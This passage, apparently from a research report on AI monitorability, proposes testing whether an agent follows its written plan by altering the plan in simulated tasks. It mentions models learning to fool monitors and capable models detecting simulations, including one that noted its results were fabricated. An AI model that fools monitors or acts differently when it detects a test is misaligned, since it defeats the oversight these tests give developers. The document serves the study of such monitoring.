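They propose training reasoning directly, but without using a particular monitor that the model could learn to fool. After adjusting for length, they found no meaningful increase in control over reasoning on a science test. This result is encouraging but narrow, and a developer who adopted the method would still want to compare against some plans that had not been shaped by any reward.

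### Testing a plan by altering it

A monitor can learn more from changing a plan than from reading it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, includes intervention among its three ways of evaluating how well a model can be monitored. Li and colleagues intervened by changing the number in SelfBudgeter's budget field, and Järviniemi and colleagues by editing the agent's summary. The training experiments with written plans did not test the effect of changing the plan.

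For the agent that planned to edit *parse_date*, a developer could restore the state of the task just after planning and make one change at a time:

- Replace *parse_date* with another plausible function. If the agent edits *parse_date* anyway without mentioning the change, the plan was not guiding that step.
- Add a harmless but pointless step, such as opening an unrelated file. An agent that always carries it out may be following the plan too closely, and its match rate will overstate how sensible its work is.
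- Add a step that the user has forbidden. The agent should refuse it and record why, even though refusing lowers the match.
- Remove the plan altogether. If the agent does the same things in the same order, the original match showed only that the plan was a good forecast.

Each change needs repeated runs because an agent may act differently on a second attempt, even with the same plan. The tests also need a simulated environment, since nobody should let an agent carry out a forbidden step on a live system. The most capable models may detect the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their summary-editing experiments for this reason, and in their larger evaluation it wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.
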